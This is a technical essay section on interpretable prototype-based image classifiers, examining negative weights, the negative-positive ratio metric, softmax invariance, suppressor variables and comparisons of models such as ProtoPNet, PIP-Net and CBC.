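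The L1 penalty in the last stage then lowers the NPR. It penalises weights of 0.3 and −0.3 equally, but it applies only to the weights to other classes, where the negative ones are.

How well this works varies. Singh and Yow (2021) report in *Object or Background* that they could hardly get the weights to other classes to zero. Schlinge and colleagues started these weights at 0, but the last stage still produced some negative ones. ProtoPool, which also starts with weights of 1 and 0, ended up with negative weights too.

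The classification loss can also produce negative weights. When several labels can apply to one image, models are often trained with binary cross-entropy, which converts each label's score into a separate probability. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, so an absent label needs a score well below 0 to get a low probability. Similarity scores are not negative, so a model without a bias (a constant added to a class score) can only produce such a score with negative weights. Schlinge and colleagues noticed that models trained with such losses tend to learn negative weights, so for their animal attributes they chose a margin loss, which only requires the correct labels to score higher than the others by some margin.

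PIP-Net's cut-off rules out negative weights, so its NPR is always 0, however well or badly the model is trained.

NPR does not apply to ProtoTree, which has no signed weights, even though every branch for a missing prototype uses evidence from absence.

### The case against negative reasoning

The argument for positive weights is that prototype explanations show matching patches, and a positive weight makes each match a reason for the prediction. For example, if a bird's wing looks like a cardinal's wing, the bird is probably a cardinal. An absent part has no patch to show, which is a good objection to using absence as evidence. The objection is weaker against ProtoPNet's negative weights because they matter only when a part is present. The model can still show the cardinal wing that lowered the blue jay's score.

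Designers also assume that people explain their classifications with positive evidence. Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet to ornithologists and physicians, who point out typical features and let the evidence accumulate. Nauta and colleagues cite a psychological theory that people recognise objects by dividing them into components. Neither paper tests whether people find negative evidence harder to follow. People do use negative evidence, for instance when they tell two similar birds apart because one has no wing bars.

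Ruling out classes is also inefficient when there are many of them. Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations of the form "this bird is a blue jay because it is not a cardinal". With 200 species, knowing that a bird is not a cardinal leaves 199 possibilities. This objection is much weaker for a medical test with two outcomes, because ruling out one identifies the other.

Negative weights also make near-zero scores on unfamiliar inputs ambiguous. If all weights are positive, such a score can only mean that the model found little evidence for the class, but if some are negative, it could also mean that strong evidence for and against the class cancelled out, such as 3 points for and 3 against. PIP-Net's way of abstaining depends on a near-zero score having only the first meaning. Using only positive weights also makes it easier to handle a picture of a cat and a dog together, because the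 cat's parts don't lower the dog's score.

Nauta and colleagues tested how well PIP-Net detects unfamiliar images. They set a score threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of images from its own dataset, then showed it images from the other datasets. The table gives the share of these images that it wrongly accepted.

| Training dataset | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
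|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds (CUB) | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

PIP-Net rejected most unfamiliar images, but the test did not include a version with negative weights, so we can't tell how much the positive weights contributed. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, offer a different explanation for many prototype models: when a model measures distances to prototypes, an image far from all of them provides little evidence for one class over another. They list other prototype models that can detect unfamiliar inputs without banning negative weights. Positive weights make a low score easier to interpret, but they don't seem to be necessary for detecting unfamiliar images.

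### NP-ProtoPNet: keeping the negative weights

Singh and Yow also introduced NP-ProtoPNet, a variant of ProtoPNet that deliberately uses negative reasoning. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, explain that it gives positive and negative evidence equal standing and that its designers demonstrated it by detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. They also point out a drawback. The model may have high confidence that an image does not belong to classes A, B or C but only mild confidence that it belongs to D. The rejections then dominate the decision, and the explanation contains little about D.

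In the follow-up model Ps-ProtoPNet, Singh and Yow give each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and a negative weight, chosen between −0.1 and −1, for the others. They skip ProtoPNet's last training stage, so these weights never change. They also make the prototypes larger than a single patch, to make it harder for the model to rely on small pieces of background.

In the worked example, a CT scan of a Covid-19 patient has a total similarity of about 0.579 to the ten Covid prototypes, and about 0.002 each to the ten prototypes for normal lungs and the ten for pneumonia. With negative weights of −1, the class scores are 0.574 for Covid and −0.579 for both normal and pneumonia. The model has 30 positive weights and 60 negative ones, so its NPR is 2.

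With zeros in place of the negative weights, Covid would still win this case by 0.579 to 0.002. When all the negative weights are equal, replacing them with zeros in the trained model never changes which class wins, so any effect they have on accuracy must come from training.

Singh and Yow compared the models on 25,658 test scans from three classes: Covid-19, pneumonia and normal.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | NP-ProtoPNet | Ps-ProtoPNet | Network alone |
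|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.84% | 98.23% | 98.83% | 99.03% |
| VGG-19 | 96.54% | 98.23% | 98.53% | 98.71% |
| ResNet-34 | 97.05% | 98.45% | 98.97% | 99.24% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.20% | 98.48% | 98.85% | 99.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.81% | 98.83% | 99.24% | 99.32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.76% | 98.88% | 99.02% | 99.41% |

NP-ProtoPNet is more accurate than ProtoPNet with every network, but the margin ranges from 10 points with ResNet-152 to 0.02 with DenseNet-121. The large margins come mostly from weak ProtoPNets. With ResNet-152, ProtoPNet is 11 points less accurate than the network alone, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a loss of at most 3.5 points on birds. Some of these ProtoPNets may have trained badly. Ps-ProtoPNet's further gains are hard to attribute to negative reasoning because its prototypes also have a different size.

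These results show that a model can keep its negative weights and still be accurate. They are weak evidence that the weights improve accuracy, and they don't show whether a radiologist would find the explanations easier or harder to use.

### Negative reasoning as evidence from absence

Part of the disagreement is about the term "negative reasoning", which Saralajew and colleagues find has no agreed meaning in the literature. In ProtoPNet, it means that a prototype with a negative weight lowers the score when it is present, whereas in their own line of work it means that the absence of a feature counts in favour of a class.

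If a part is missing and its similarity score is 0, a weight of −2 contributes −2 × 0 = 0, so the part's absence adds nothing to the class's score. NPR therefore counts weights that lower the score when a part is present, although Schlinge and colleagues describe a high ratio as reliance on absence.

Saralajew and colleagues build evidence from absence into a model called Classification-by-Components, or CBC. Its components play the role of prototypes. For each component *k* and class *c*, the model uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

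- *d*ₖ is the probability that the component is present in the image.
- *r*ₖ is the probability that class *c* requires it to be present. A value of 0 means that the class requires it to be absent.
- *b*ₖ is the component's importance for class *c*. These values sum to one for each class.

The class score is

score of class *c* = sum over *k* of *b*ₖ × [*r*ₖ*d*ₖ + (1 − *r*ₖ)(1 − *d*ₖ)]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the image agrees with the class about that component, either because the component is required and present or because it is unwanted and absent. A score of 1 means full agreement. If *r*ₖ is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the image shows, so the component does not affect the outcome.

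One example is the vermilion flycatcher, a red bird that resembles a cardinal but has a slim, pointed beak. The model counts both the pointed beak and the absence of the cardinal's broad beak as evidence for the flycatcher. In an illustration with invented numbers, the pointed beak has an importance of 0.6 and must be present, while the broad beak has an importance of 0.4 and must be absent. If a photograph contains the pointed beak with probability 0.9 and the broad beak with probability 0.1, the flycatcher scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9.

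The same score can take the form of a weighted sum with a bias:

0.6 × (pointed beak) − 0.4 × (broad beak) + 0.4 = 0.54 − 0.04 + 0.4 = 0.9

The bias of 0.4 raises the class's score in advance for the absence of a broad beak, and the negative weight removes that increase if a broad beak is present. ProtoPNet has the negative weight but not the bias. NPR can't distinguish the two cases because it is calculated from the weights alone.

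### What CBC's results show

A model with only positive weights, and so an NPR of 0, can still score a weaker match above a stronger one if the weaker match has a large enough weight. CBC addresses this by requiring the importances to sum to one. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIP-Net's weights on CUB average 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At those averages, a blue jay part with a presence score of 0.30 adds 4.2 points, while a green jay part with a higher score of 0.45 adds only 3.9. In one of their examples, PIP-Net mistook a fish crow for a raven because a hooked-beak prototype with a large weight outweighed a better match to the crow's feathers.

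To compare the designs, they replaced PIP-Net's classification layer with CBC and kept the ConvNeXt network. They also trained a version of CBC without evidence from absence.

| Model | CUB | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| CBC, positive reasoning only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's higher accuracy to negative reasoning. The bottom row only partly supports this, because PIP-Net doesn't use negative reasoning either and reaches 84.3% on CUB. The drop to 28.6% must come from the combination of not counting absence as evidence and requiring the weights to sum to one.

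A simple case suggests why the combination is so damaging. Suppose species A has a red wing, and species B has a red wing and a crest. If all of A's weight is on the wing, A scores 1 on a photograph of B. B cannot score more than 1, so it can at best tie. PIP-Net avoids the tie by giving B larger weights, while CBC lets A require that the crest be absent, which lowers A's score on that photograph.

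Comparing PIP-Net with the full CBC gives a fairer measure of its shortfall, which is 3.5 points on CUB, 4.8 on Cars and 1.9 on Pets. Even this shortfall has more than one possible cause, since the two models also use different classification losses.

An experiment on handwritten digits, without an underlying neural network, gave similar results. CBC reached 87.4%, the positive-only version 77.3%, and a comparable classifier with unrestricted weights 92.2%. Using evidence from absence recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost by restricting the weights.

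### A class defined by absence

Narayanan and Bergen suggest that negative or tree-like reasoning may help when the absence of a crucial pattern matters, as it can in predicting extreme weather. A lung scan without a lesion is a simple example. The following comparison assumes that similarity scores are 0 or 1 and that every scan contains some normal tissue. Each cell gives the "healthy" score, then the "diseased" score.

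| Model | Healthy scan | Scan with a lesion | Photo of a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion counts 1 for diseased | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lesion counts 1 for diseased and −1 for healthy | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Normal tissue counts 1 for healthy, lesion counts 2 for diseased | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Normal tissue counts 1 for healthy, lesion counts 1 for diseased and −1 for healthy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
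| CBC: lesion required for diseased, unwanted for healthy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A non-negative model with only a lesion prototype cannot recognise a healthy scan, because both classes score 0. Adding a negative weight from the prototype to the healthy class doesn't help, because the lesion score it multiplies is 0. In ProtoPNet, similarity scores never quite reach zero, so the negative weight would make the model call every scan diseased. For example, a lesion score of 0.05 would give −0.05 for healthy and 0.05 for diseased.

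A non-negative model can solve the problem if it has a prototype for something that healthy scans contain. This works in the third row because the lesion has a large enough weight to outweigh the tissue. However, the explanation is poor: the scan is classified as healthy "because it contains normal tissue", but scans with lesions contain normal tissue too. The similarity score records only the best match in the image, so it can be just as high for a diseased lung. The low lesion score separates the scans, but a local explanation that lists only prototypes scoring above 0.1 would leave it out.

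The fourth row uses a negative weight and makes the same predictions as the third row for every lung scan. Its explanation of a healthy scan is no better, because the lesion prototype still contributes nothing and drops off the list. The negative weight appears in the explanation only when there is a lesion. Of these models, only CBC includes the absence of a lesion as a reason for "healthy".

As a result, CBC classifies the chair as healthy. This is correct in the sense that a chair has no lesion, but it is not a useful answer from a medical system. A bias in favour of "healthy" would cause the same mistake. Classifying by absence also conflicts with PIP-Net's way of abstaining, because if the absence of a part is enough to put an image in a class, an image with no familiar parts belongs to that class. To recognise healthy lungs and reject chairs, a model needs evidence that the image shows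 a lung as well as evidence that it shows no lesion.

CBC cannot solve the "sun or dog" task if its only components are the sun and the dog, each either fully present or fully absent. For any class, its score on a picture with only a sun and its score on a picture with only a dog must add up to 1, because each share of importance is satisfied by exactly one of the two pictures. To classify both pictures correctly, CBC would have to score "sun or dog" higher than "neither" on each, which is impossible because the two classes' scores have the same sum.

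Adding a third component that appears in every picture, such as grass, solves the problem. Let "sun or dog" require all three components, and let "neither" require all three to be absent, with importances of 0.4 for the sun, 0.4 for the dog and 0.2 for the grass. An empty lawn scores 0.2 for "sun or dog" and 0.8 for "neither", and a lawn with only a dog scores 0.6 and 0.4. The grass works as a bias, and CBC's explanation for the empty lawn would sensibly be the missing sun and dog. A non-negative model could use grass as positive evidence for "neither", but then its explanation for the empty lawn would be the grass.

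Another approach is to learn separate prototypes for absence. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) adapts ProtoTEx, a text classifier whose positive and negative prototypes are meant to help it distinguish the presence of a class's features from their absence. If an image model gave positive weights to such prototypes, its NPR could be 0 even though much of its evidence came from what the image lacks.

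## When the sign of a weight misleads

The version of the toy bird classifier that recognised a cardinal by negative reasoning alone had two non-zero weights, both −2, linking the blue tail to the cardinal and the red wing to the blue jay. Adding 2 to the tail's and the wing's weights for both classes gives the tail weights of 0 for the cardinal and 2 for the blue jay, and the wing weights of 2 for the cardinal and 0 for the blue jay. For the cardinal photograph, the cardinal and blue jay scores change from −0.1 and −1.8 to 1.8 and 0.1. The cardinal still leads by 1.7, so softmax still gives it a probability of 85%. The classifier's non-zero weights are now all positive, but its predictions are the same.

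### Softmax ignores a constant shared by all classes

This works for any prototype in any model that ends in a softmax. Suppose we add a constant *g* to all of one prototype's class weights. If the prototype has a similarity score *s*, every class score *o* rises by *gs*, and the probability of class *k* becomes

exp(*o*ₖ + *gs*) / sum over *l* of exp(*o*ₗ + *gs*)
= [exp(*gs*) × exp(*o*ₖ)] / [exp(*gs*) × sum over *l* of exp(*o*ₗ)] = exp(*o*ₖ) / sum over *l* of exp(*o*ₗ)

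which is the original probability.

With *K* classes, a prototype's weights in ProtoPNet start as (1, −0.5, ..., −0.5), with its own class first. Adding 0.5 to each gives (1.5, 0, ..., 0). The NPR falls from *K* − 1 to 0 and the sparsity rises from 0 to 1 − 1/*K*, but the model's probabilities for every photograph stay the same.

Chen and colleagues explain the −0.5 by saying that similarity to another class's prototype should lower a class's predicted probability. A weight of 0 also lowers it under softmax, because the other class's score goes up and the probabilities must sum to one. The effect depends on the difference between the two weights. ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5 differ by 1.5, while ProtoPool's weights of 1 and 0 differ by only 1, so the two sets are not equivalent.

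The L1 penalty in ProtoPNet's last training stage adds up the sizes of the weights to other classes, so it depends on the constant added to all of a prototype's weights. At least at the start, training can lower the penalty by moving weights from −0.5 to 0 and from 1 to 1.5, without changing how the model classifies. If more than half of a prototype's weights to other classes were negative, adding a small constant to all its weights would lower the penalty without changing the classification loss. So when this stage has fully converged, at most half of them can be negative. A trained ProtoPNet with a higher share probably stopped training too early.

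When a prototype's weights to other classes differ from each other, a low NPR and a high sparsity may require adding different constants to its weights. Suppose a prototype has a weight of 1.2 for its own species, −0.1 for one similar species and 0 for the other 198. Its NPR is 1 and its sparsity is 99%. Adding 0.1 to every weight removes the only negative one but also turns 198 zeros into 0.1, so the NPR falls to 0 and the sparsity to 0.5%. Subtracting each prototype's lowest weight from all its weights brings the NPR of any softmax model down to 0 in the same way. The sparsity should be calculated after this step too, so that both numbers are based on the same weights.

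Global size is affected too. A sky prototype with a weight of 0.3 for every class counts as used, but subtracting 0.3 from each weight makes them all zero without changing any probability. In a softmax model, a prototype has no influence if its weights are the same for every class, even if they aren't zero.

### Two classes

With two classes, removing the negative weights never reduces sparsity. If a prototype's weights are *a* and *b*, subtracting the smaller one from both leaves one zero and one positive weight, or two zeros if *a* and *b* were equal. Any two-class softmax model therefore has an equivalent version with an NPR of 0 and a sparsity of at least 50%.

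*Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes a model of this type, a ProtoPNet with prototypes for a benign and a malignant class. If one of its prototypes had weights of −2 for malignant and 0 for benign, we could equally write them as 0 for malignant and 2 for benign, so "counts against malignant" and "counts for benign" describe the same calculation.

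*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) presents a prototype model that replaces any negative weight with zero and has no bias, so each class score is a sum of supporting evidence. Because the model only has to pick the higher of two scores, nonnegative weights can express every classifier that unrestricted weights could express with the same prototypes. The restriction may still affect which classifier training finds.

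### Zhang and colleagues' axioms

When many tables of weights give the same predictions, we have to choose which one to show a user. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) studied this choice for a broader family of models, called additive models, in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*. In these models, each feature has one curve per class, which shows how many points the feature adds to that class's score at each of the feature's values. The model sums the points and applies a softmax. A prototype layer is the special case in which every curve is a straight line through zero and the weight is its slope.

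One paper proves that adding the same curve to all of a feature's class curves leaves every probability unchanged. It plots six models with one feature and three classes. In one plot all three curves rise, in another all three fall, and in a third they oscillate. All six models make identical predictions: as the feature increases, class A becomes more likely and classes B and C less likely. A reader of the plot with three rising curves would wrongly conclude that B and C become more likely too.

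Two-class models with a single curve per feature don't have this problem, since the curve rises exactly where the probability does. Zhang and colleagues turned what makes those plots readable into two axioms:

- Monotonicity: a class's curve must rise where the average predicted probability of that class rises, and fall where it falls. The average is over cases that share the same value of the feature, and it uses the logarithm of the probability.
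- Smoothness: among all equivalent versions, the curves should have the least total variation, measured by squaring their slopes and jumps and adding them up. This removes jumps that have no counterpart in the predictions.

Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API) takes a trained model and finds the equivalent version that meets both conditions. It relies on a second property of softmax. When one feature changes, ranking the classes by change in score gives the same order as ranking them by proportional change in probability. There is therefore always a constant that can be subtracted from every class's slope to give each one the right sign. API starts with the average slope over all classes, which gives the smallest sum of squares, and adjusts the constant only if a sign would be wrong.

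For a prototype layer, the required signs follow from a short formula. As the prototype's similarity score rises, the logarithm of class *k*'s probability changes at the rate

*w*ₖ − (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … )

where the *w*'s are the prototype's class weights and the *p*'s are the current class probabilities. A class becomes more likely only if its weight is above this weighted average.

In an invented example, a prototype has weights of 3 for the cardinal, 1 for the blue jay and 0 for the sparrow. In images where the model gives these birds probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.4, so a higher similarity score makes the cardinal and the blue jay more likely and the sparrow less likely. Subtracting the plain average of 1.33 would give the blue jay −0.33, which has the wrong sign. API would subtract only 1 and display 2, 0 and −1. But in images where the probabilities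 are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average is 2.5, and the same prototype makes the blue jay less likely despite its positive weight. No single sign for the blue jay is right in both groups of images. API can subtract a different constant at each similarity score, but the result is then a curve instead of a table of weights.

Applied to ProtoPNet's starting weights for 200 species, the axioms favour a table that does badly on the compactness metrics:

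| Version | Weight for own species | Weight for each other species | Sum of squares | NPR | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ProtoPNet starts | 1 | −0.5 | 50.75 | 199 | 0% |
| No negative weights | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Smallest sum of squares | 1.4925 | −0.0075 | 2.24 | 199 | 0% |

All three rows give the same probabilities. The last one satisfies both axioms, and its small negative weights are accurate in that a good match to a cardinal prototype makes each of the other 199 species less likely. The middle row has 199 fewer numbers to read and only a slightly larger sum of squares, so it seems the more sensible choice for a prototype layer. With that row, the reader has to remember that a weight of 0 doesn't mean the probability stays the same.

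Zhang and colleagues tried API on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: alive, ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual display fixes the curves for "alive" at zero, and the risk of all 11 causes then appears to fall as birthweight rises to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death". With API, the plots showed that the smallest babies are less likely than others to die in accidents, and that deaths from congenital malformations peak at a birthweight of about 1,500 grams. Medical experts confirmed these patterns. The example demonstrates well that an exact display can mislead, but it rests on the reactions of a few experts, without a controlled comparison of readers.

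### Where the argument stops

Adding the same constant to a prototype's weights for every class never changes which class has the highest score, with or without a softmax. It does change the scores, which some models use directly. PIP-Net uses softmax only in training, and Nauta and colleagues treat low scores for every class as abstaining. Suppose an unfamiliar image scores 0.2 and 0.1 for two classes, and a sky prototype is fully present in it. Adding 5 to that prototype's weights raises the scores to 5.2 and 5.1, so the ranking is the same but the model no longer appears to abstain. PIP-Net's logarithm also makes its probabilities sensitive to the constant during training. Its ban on negative weights is therefore a real restriction.

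The argument also fails when a model converts each label's score into a separate probability with a sigmoid function, as models trained with binary cross-entropy do. Adding 2 to a score of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 88%. A shared constant has no effect on the margin loss that Schlinge and colleagues chose for their animal attributes, but it can change the predictions if the model assigns every attribute whose score exceeds a fixed cut-off.

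I think NPR is defensible as a measure of the display, because users see the weights as the model stores them. Taking 2 points off the blue jay's score reads differently from adding 2 points to the cardinal's, and readers may find the second easier to understand. This is a weaker reason to constrain training, since a designer who wants to display a softmax model with positive weights can subtract a constant after training without losing accuracy.

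### Weights that cancel noise

The constant only partly explains why signs can mislead. Shifting the weights by any constant doesn't change the difference between a prototype's weights for two classes, but even that difference can give the wrong idea of how the prototype relates to the class.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the signal of interest *s* together with a distractor *d*, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the distractor:

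*x*₁ = *s* + *d*
*x*₂ = *d*

Let *s* be 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent. The first sensor alone is unreliable because it reads 3 when the signal is absent and the distractor is 3, but only 1 when the signal is present and there is no distractor. Subtracting the second sensor's reading gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*, which is always correct, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

The second sensor is unrelated to the signal and helps only by removing noise from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Someone reading these weights would wrongly conclude that activity at the second sensor is evidence against the signal.

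A suppressor's weight can be positive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) writes the example in a general form, with *x*₁ = *as* + *bd* and *x*₂ = *cd*. The weights that recover *s* are 1/*a* and −*b*/(*ac*), so the second can have either sign and any size. Haufe and colleagues also constructed a case with random noise in which the best classifier gives the uninformative channel a positive weight, twice as large as the informative channel's. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel alone has 0.04, and the two combined have 0.92.

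Banning negative weights doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a suppressor in a two-class softmax model has weights of −1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Adding 1 to both weights makes them 0 and 1 without changing the model's predictions. The NPR is now 0, but the heartbeat appears in the explanation as evidence that the signal is absent.

Wilming and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, and the marker's normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A good model corrects for sex by giving it a weight, and a doctor who sees that weight may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk.

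Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern. For a model with one output, each feature's value in the pattern is proportional to the feature's covariance with the output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If the signal and distractor are independent, the second sensor gets a value of 0. The original weights are proportional to the pattern only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

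### Tests of explanation methods

Wilming and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods can distinguish suppressors from informative features. They generated 100 datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class signal affected the upper left and lower left of the image, and a distractor affected the upper left and upper right. A method that highlighted the upper right therefore highlighted pixels unrelated to the class.

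In a test on linear classifiers, each method was scored on how well it ranked class-related pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, the activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. Several other methods, including SHAP, did moderately well. Some gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

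Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a case with two features whose noise is correlated. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*₁ in the informative feature and *σ*₂ in the suppressor, with correlation *r*, the suppressor's weight in the best classifier is −*rσ*₁/*σ*₂ times the informative feature's weight. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. Shuffling the suppressor or deleting its weight also makes the predictions worse, so it gets a high importance score from methods based on either step, but its value in the activation pattern is exactly zero.

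These tests define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class, so a method fails if it highlights a suppressor, even though the model uses it. Someone debugging the model would want to know about the suppressor, but someone trying to learn about the disease could be misled by it. The synthetic images also suit the activation pattern, because they come from the kind of linear process it assumes.

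### Correlated prototypes

Haufe and colleagues' argument covers features computed from the original measurements, so it also applies to similarity scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that hide part of the target as possible suppressors in image classification.

Suppose a red-wing prototype also responds to evening light, and a second prototype responds only to leaves glowing in that light. People photograph cardinals in the evening as often as they photograph other birds.

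| Photograph | Red wing | Glowing leaves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal at midday | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cardinal in the evening | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other bird at midday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other bird in the evening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The red-wing score alone would rank a different kind of bird in the evening above a cardinal at midday. A weight of −1 on glowing leaves corrects this, but it also makes them look like evidence against a cardinal, although they are equally common with both kinds of bird.

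With 200 species, a model without negative weights could make the same correction by giving the leaves a weight of 1 for each of the other 199. PIP-Net's training shrinks weights that mostly add to wrong classes, so it should tend to remove this kind of correction. That may make PIP-Net's weights easier to trust, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

The example shows that prototypes can act as suppressors, but not how often they do. Background prototypes are natural candidates for this role. Chen and colleagues found that when the training patches closest to a prototype come from several classes, the prototype usually shows background, and they suggest pruning it. If such a prototype corrects for lighting, pruning it could lower accuracy even though the prototype contains no information about the species.

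A simple check is to compare a prototype's average similarity score in cardinal photographs with its average in photographs of other birds. If the averages are about equal but the prototype's weight for the cardinal is far below its weights for other species, the prototype may be a suppressor. Comparing weights instead of signs also makes the result independent of the constant that softmax ignores.

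## The four numbers compared on the same models

Most published values of the four metrics come from models that different groups trained in different ways. Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets with the same set-up and calculated all four metrics for each model. They also included a ProtoPNet pruned by the method Chen and colleagues suggest for removing background prototypes.

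### Set-up and results

All the models use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 × 7 feature map. Schlinge and colleagues kept 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into four parts. They trained each design four times, holding back a different part for validation each time, so every value is an average over four runs. PIP-Net started with 2,048 prototypes on every dataset. ProtoPNet had ten per class, except on NICO, where it had five per class.

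The setup differs from the original papers in several ways. PIP-Net's grid is coarser, ProtoPNet's weights to other classes start at 0 instead of −0.5, and prototypes in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool have 128 numbers instead of 256. Schlinge and colleagues expected these changes to lower accuracy, and wanted to know whether the designs keep their interpretable properties when training is less than ideal.

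| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Global size | Local size | Sparsity | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 99.30% | 0.25 |
| CUB | ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 99.10% | 0.19 |
| CUB | ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 96.04% | 0.54 |
| CUB | PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 99.31% | 0 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 82.6% | 1,960 | 1,198 | 99.35% | 0.10 |
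| Cars | ProtoPNet, pruned | 81.8% | 1,786 | 1,080 | 98.78% | 0.15 |
| Cars | ProtoPool | 83.3% | 201 | 170 | 99.28% | 0.11 |
| Cars | PIP-Net | 85.8% | 514 | 69 | 99.51% | 0 |
| NICO | ProtoPNet | 90.0% | 50 | 15.6 | 60.25% | 0.46 |
| NICO | ProtoPNet, pruned | 90.2% | 50 | 15.7 | 55.05% | 0.51 |
| NICO | ProtoPool | 89.9% | 50 | 3.4 | 89.55% | 0.04 |
| NICO | PIP-Net | 91.4% | 214 | 70.8 | 98.90% | 0 |
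| AwA2 | ProtoPNet | 43.9% | 490 | 184 | 18.27% | 0.95 |
| AwA2 | ProtoPNet, pruned | 40.6% | 468 | 186 | 18.16% | 1.05 |
| AwA2 | ProtoPool | 46.3% | 168 | 88 | 96.43% | 0.24 |
| AwA2 | PIP-Net | 62.4% | 206 | 70 | 98.68% | 0 |

Accuracies on AwA2 are low, probably because an image counts as correct only if the model gets all 49 attributes right. The F1 scores, which balance missed attributes against wrongly predicted ones, are all above 91%.

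Schlinge and colleagues put the loss of accuracy on birds and cars at 5–10% for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. ProtoPool's loss on CUB is larger when measured against the 85.5% accuracy listed in the PIP-Net paper. ProtoPool was the most accurate model in that paper's comparison but is the least accurate here, so poor training may partly explain its poor compactness on birds.

### Where the metrics disagree

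PIP-Net has the highest accuracy, the highest sparsity and the lowest NPR on every dataset, though its design fixes the NPR at zero. It never has the smallest global size, because ProtoPool always uses fewer prototypes (205 against PIP-Net's 858 on CUB). Schlinge and colleagues still conclude that PIP-Net is the best model overall, in both accuracy and compactness.

On NICO, PIP-Net has the largest global size, with 214 prototypes compared with 50 for the other models. It also has the largest local size, averaging 70.8 prototypes per image compared with 3.4 for ProtoPool. This is partly because PIP-Net started with more prototypes. It discarded 90% of its 2,048 possible prototypes and still had four times as many as ProtoPNet, which started with only 50. PIP-Net's local size may also include unused prototypes, which would help explain why it differs so much from the original paper's figures.

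The global size of 214 is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 137 across the four runs. PIP-Net's size is much more stable on Cars, where the standard deviation is only 18. The first version of the paper printed a standard deviation of 0 for all of PIP-Net's accuracy and compactness results, which made them look perfectly repeatable.

PIP-Net's sparsity of 98.9% on NICO seems far better than ProtoPool's 89.55%, but most of the zeros belong to unused prototypes. The full table has 2,048 × 10 = 20,480 weights, of which 1.1%, or about 225, are non-zero. The 214 used prototypes account for only 2,140 of the weights, so

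sparsity over used prototypes = 1 − 225/2,140 = 89.5%

which is level with ProtoPool. Neither could do much better, because with ten classes the limit is 90%. (ProtoPool's percentage refers to slots, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable.)

The same calculation works for the other datasets. ProtoPNet uses all its prototypes, so its reported sparsity needs no correction.

| Dataset | PIP-Net, reported sparsity | PIP-Net, used prototypes only | ProtoPNet | Non-zero weights per class, PIP-Net | Non-zero weights per class, ProtoPNet |
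|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 99.31% | 98.4% | 99.30% | 14 | 14 |
| Cars | 99.51% | 98.0% | 99.35% | 10 | 13 |
| NICO | 98.90% | 89.5% | 60.25% | 23 | 20 |
| AwA2 | 98.68% | 86.9% | 18.27% | 27 | 400 |

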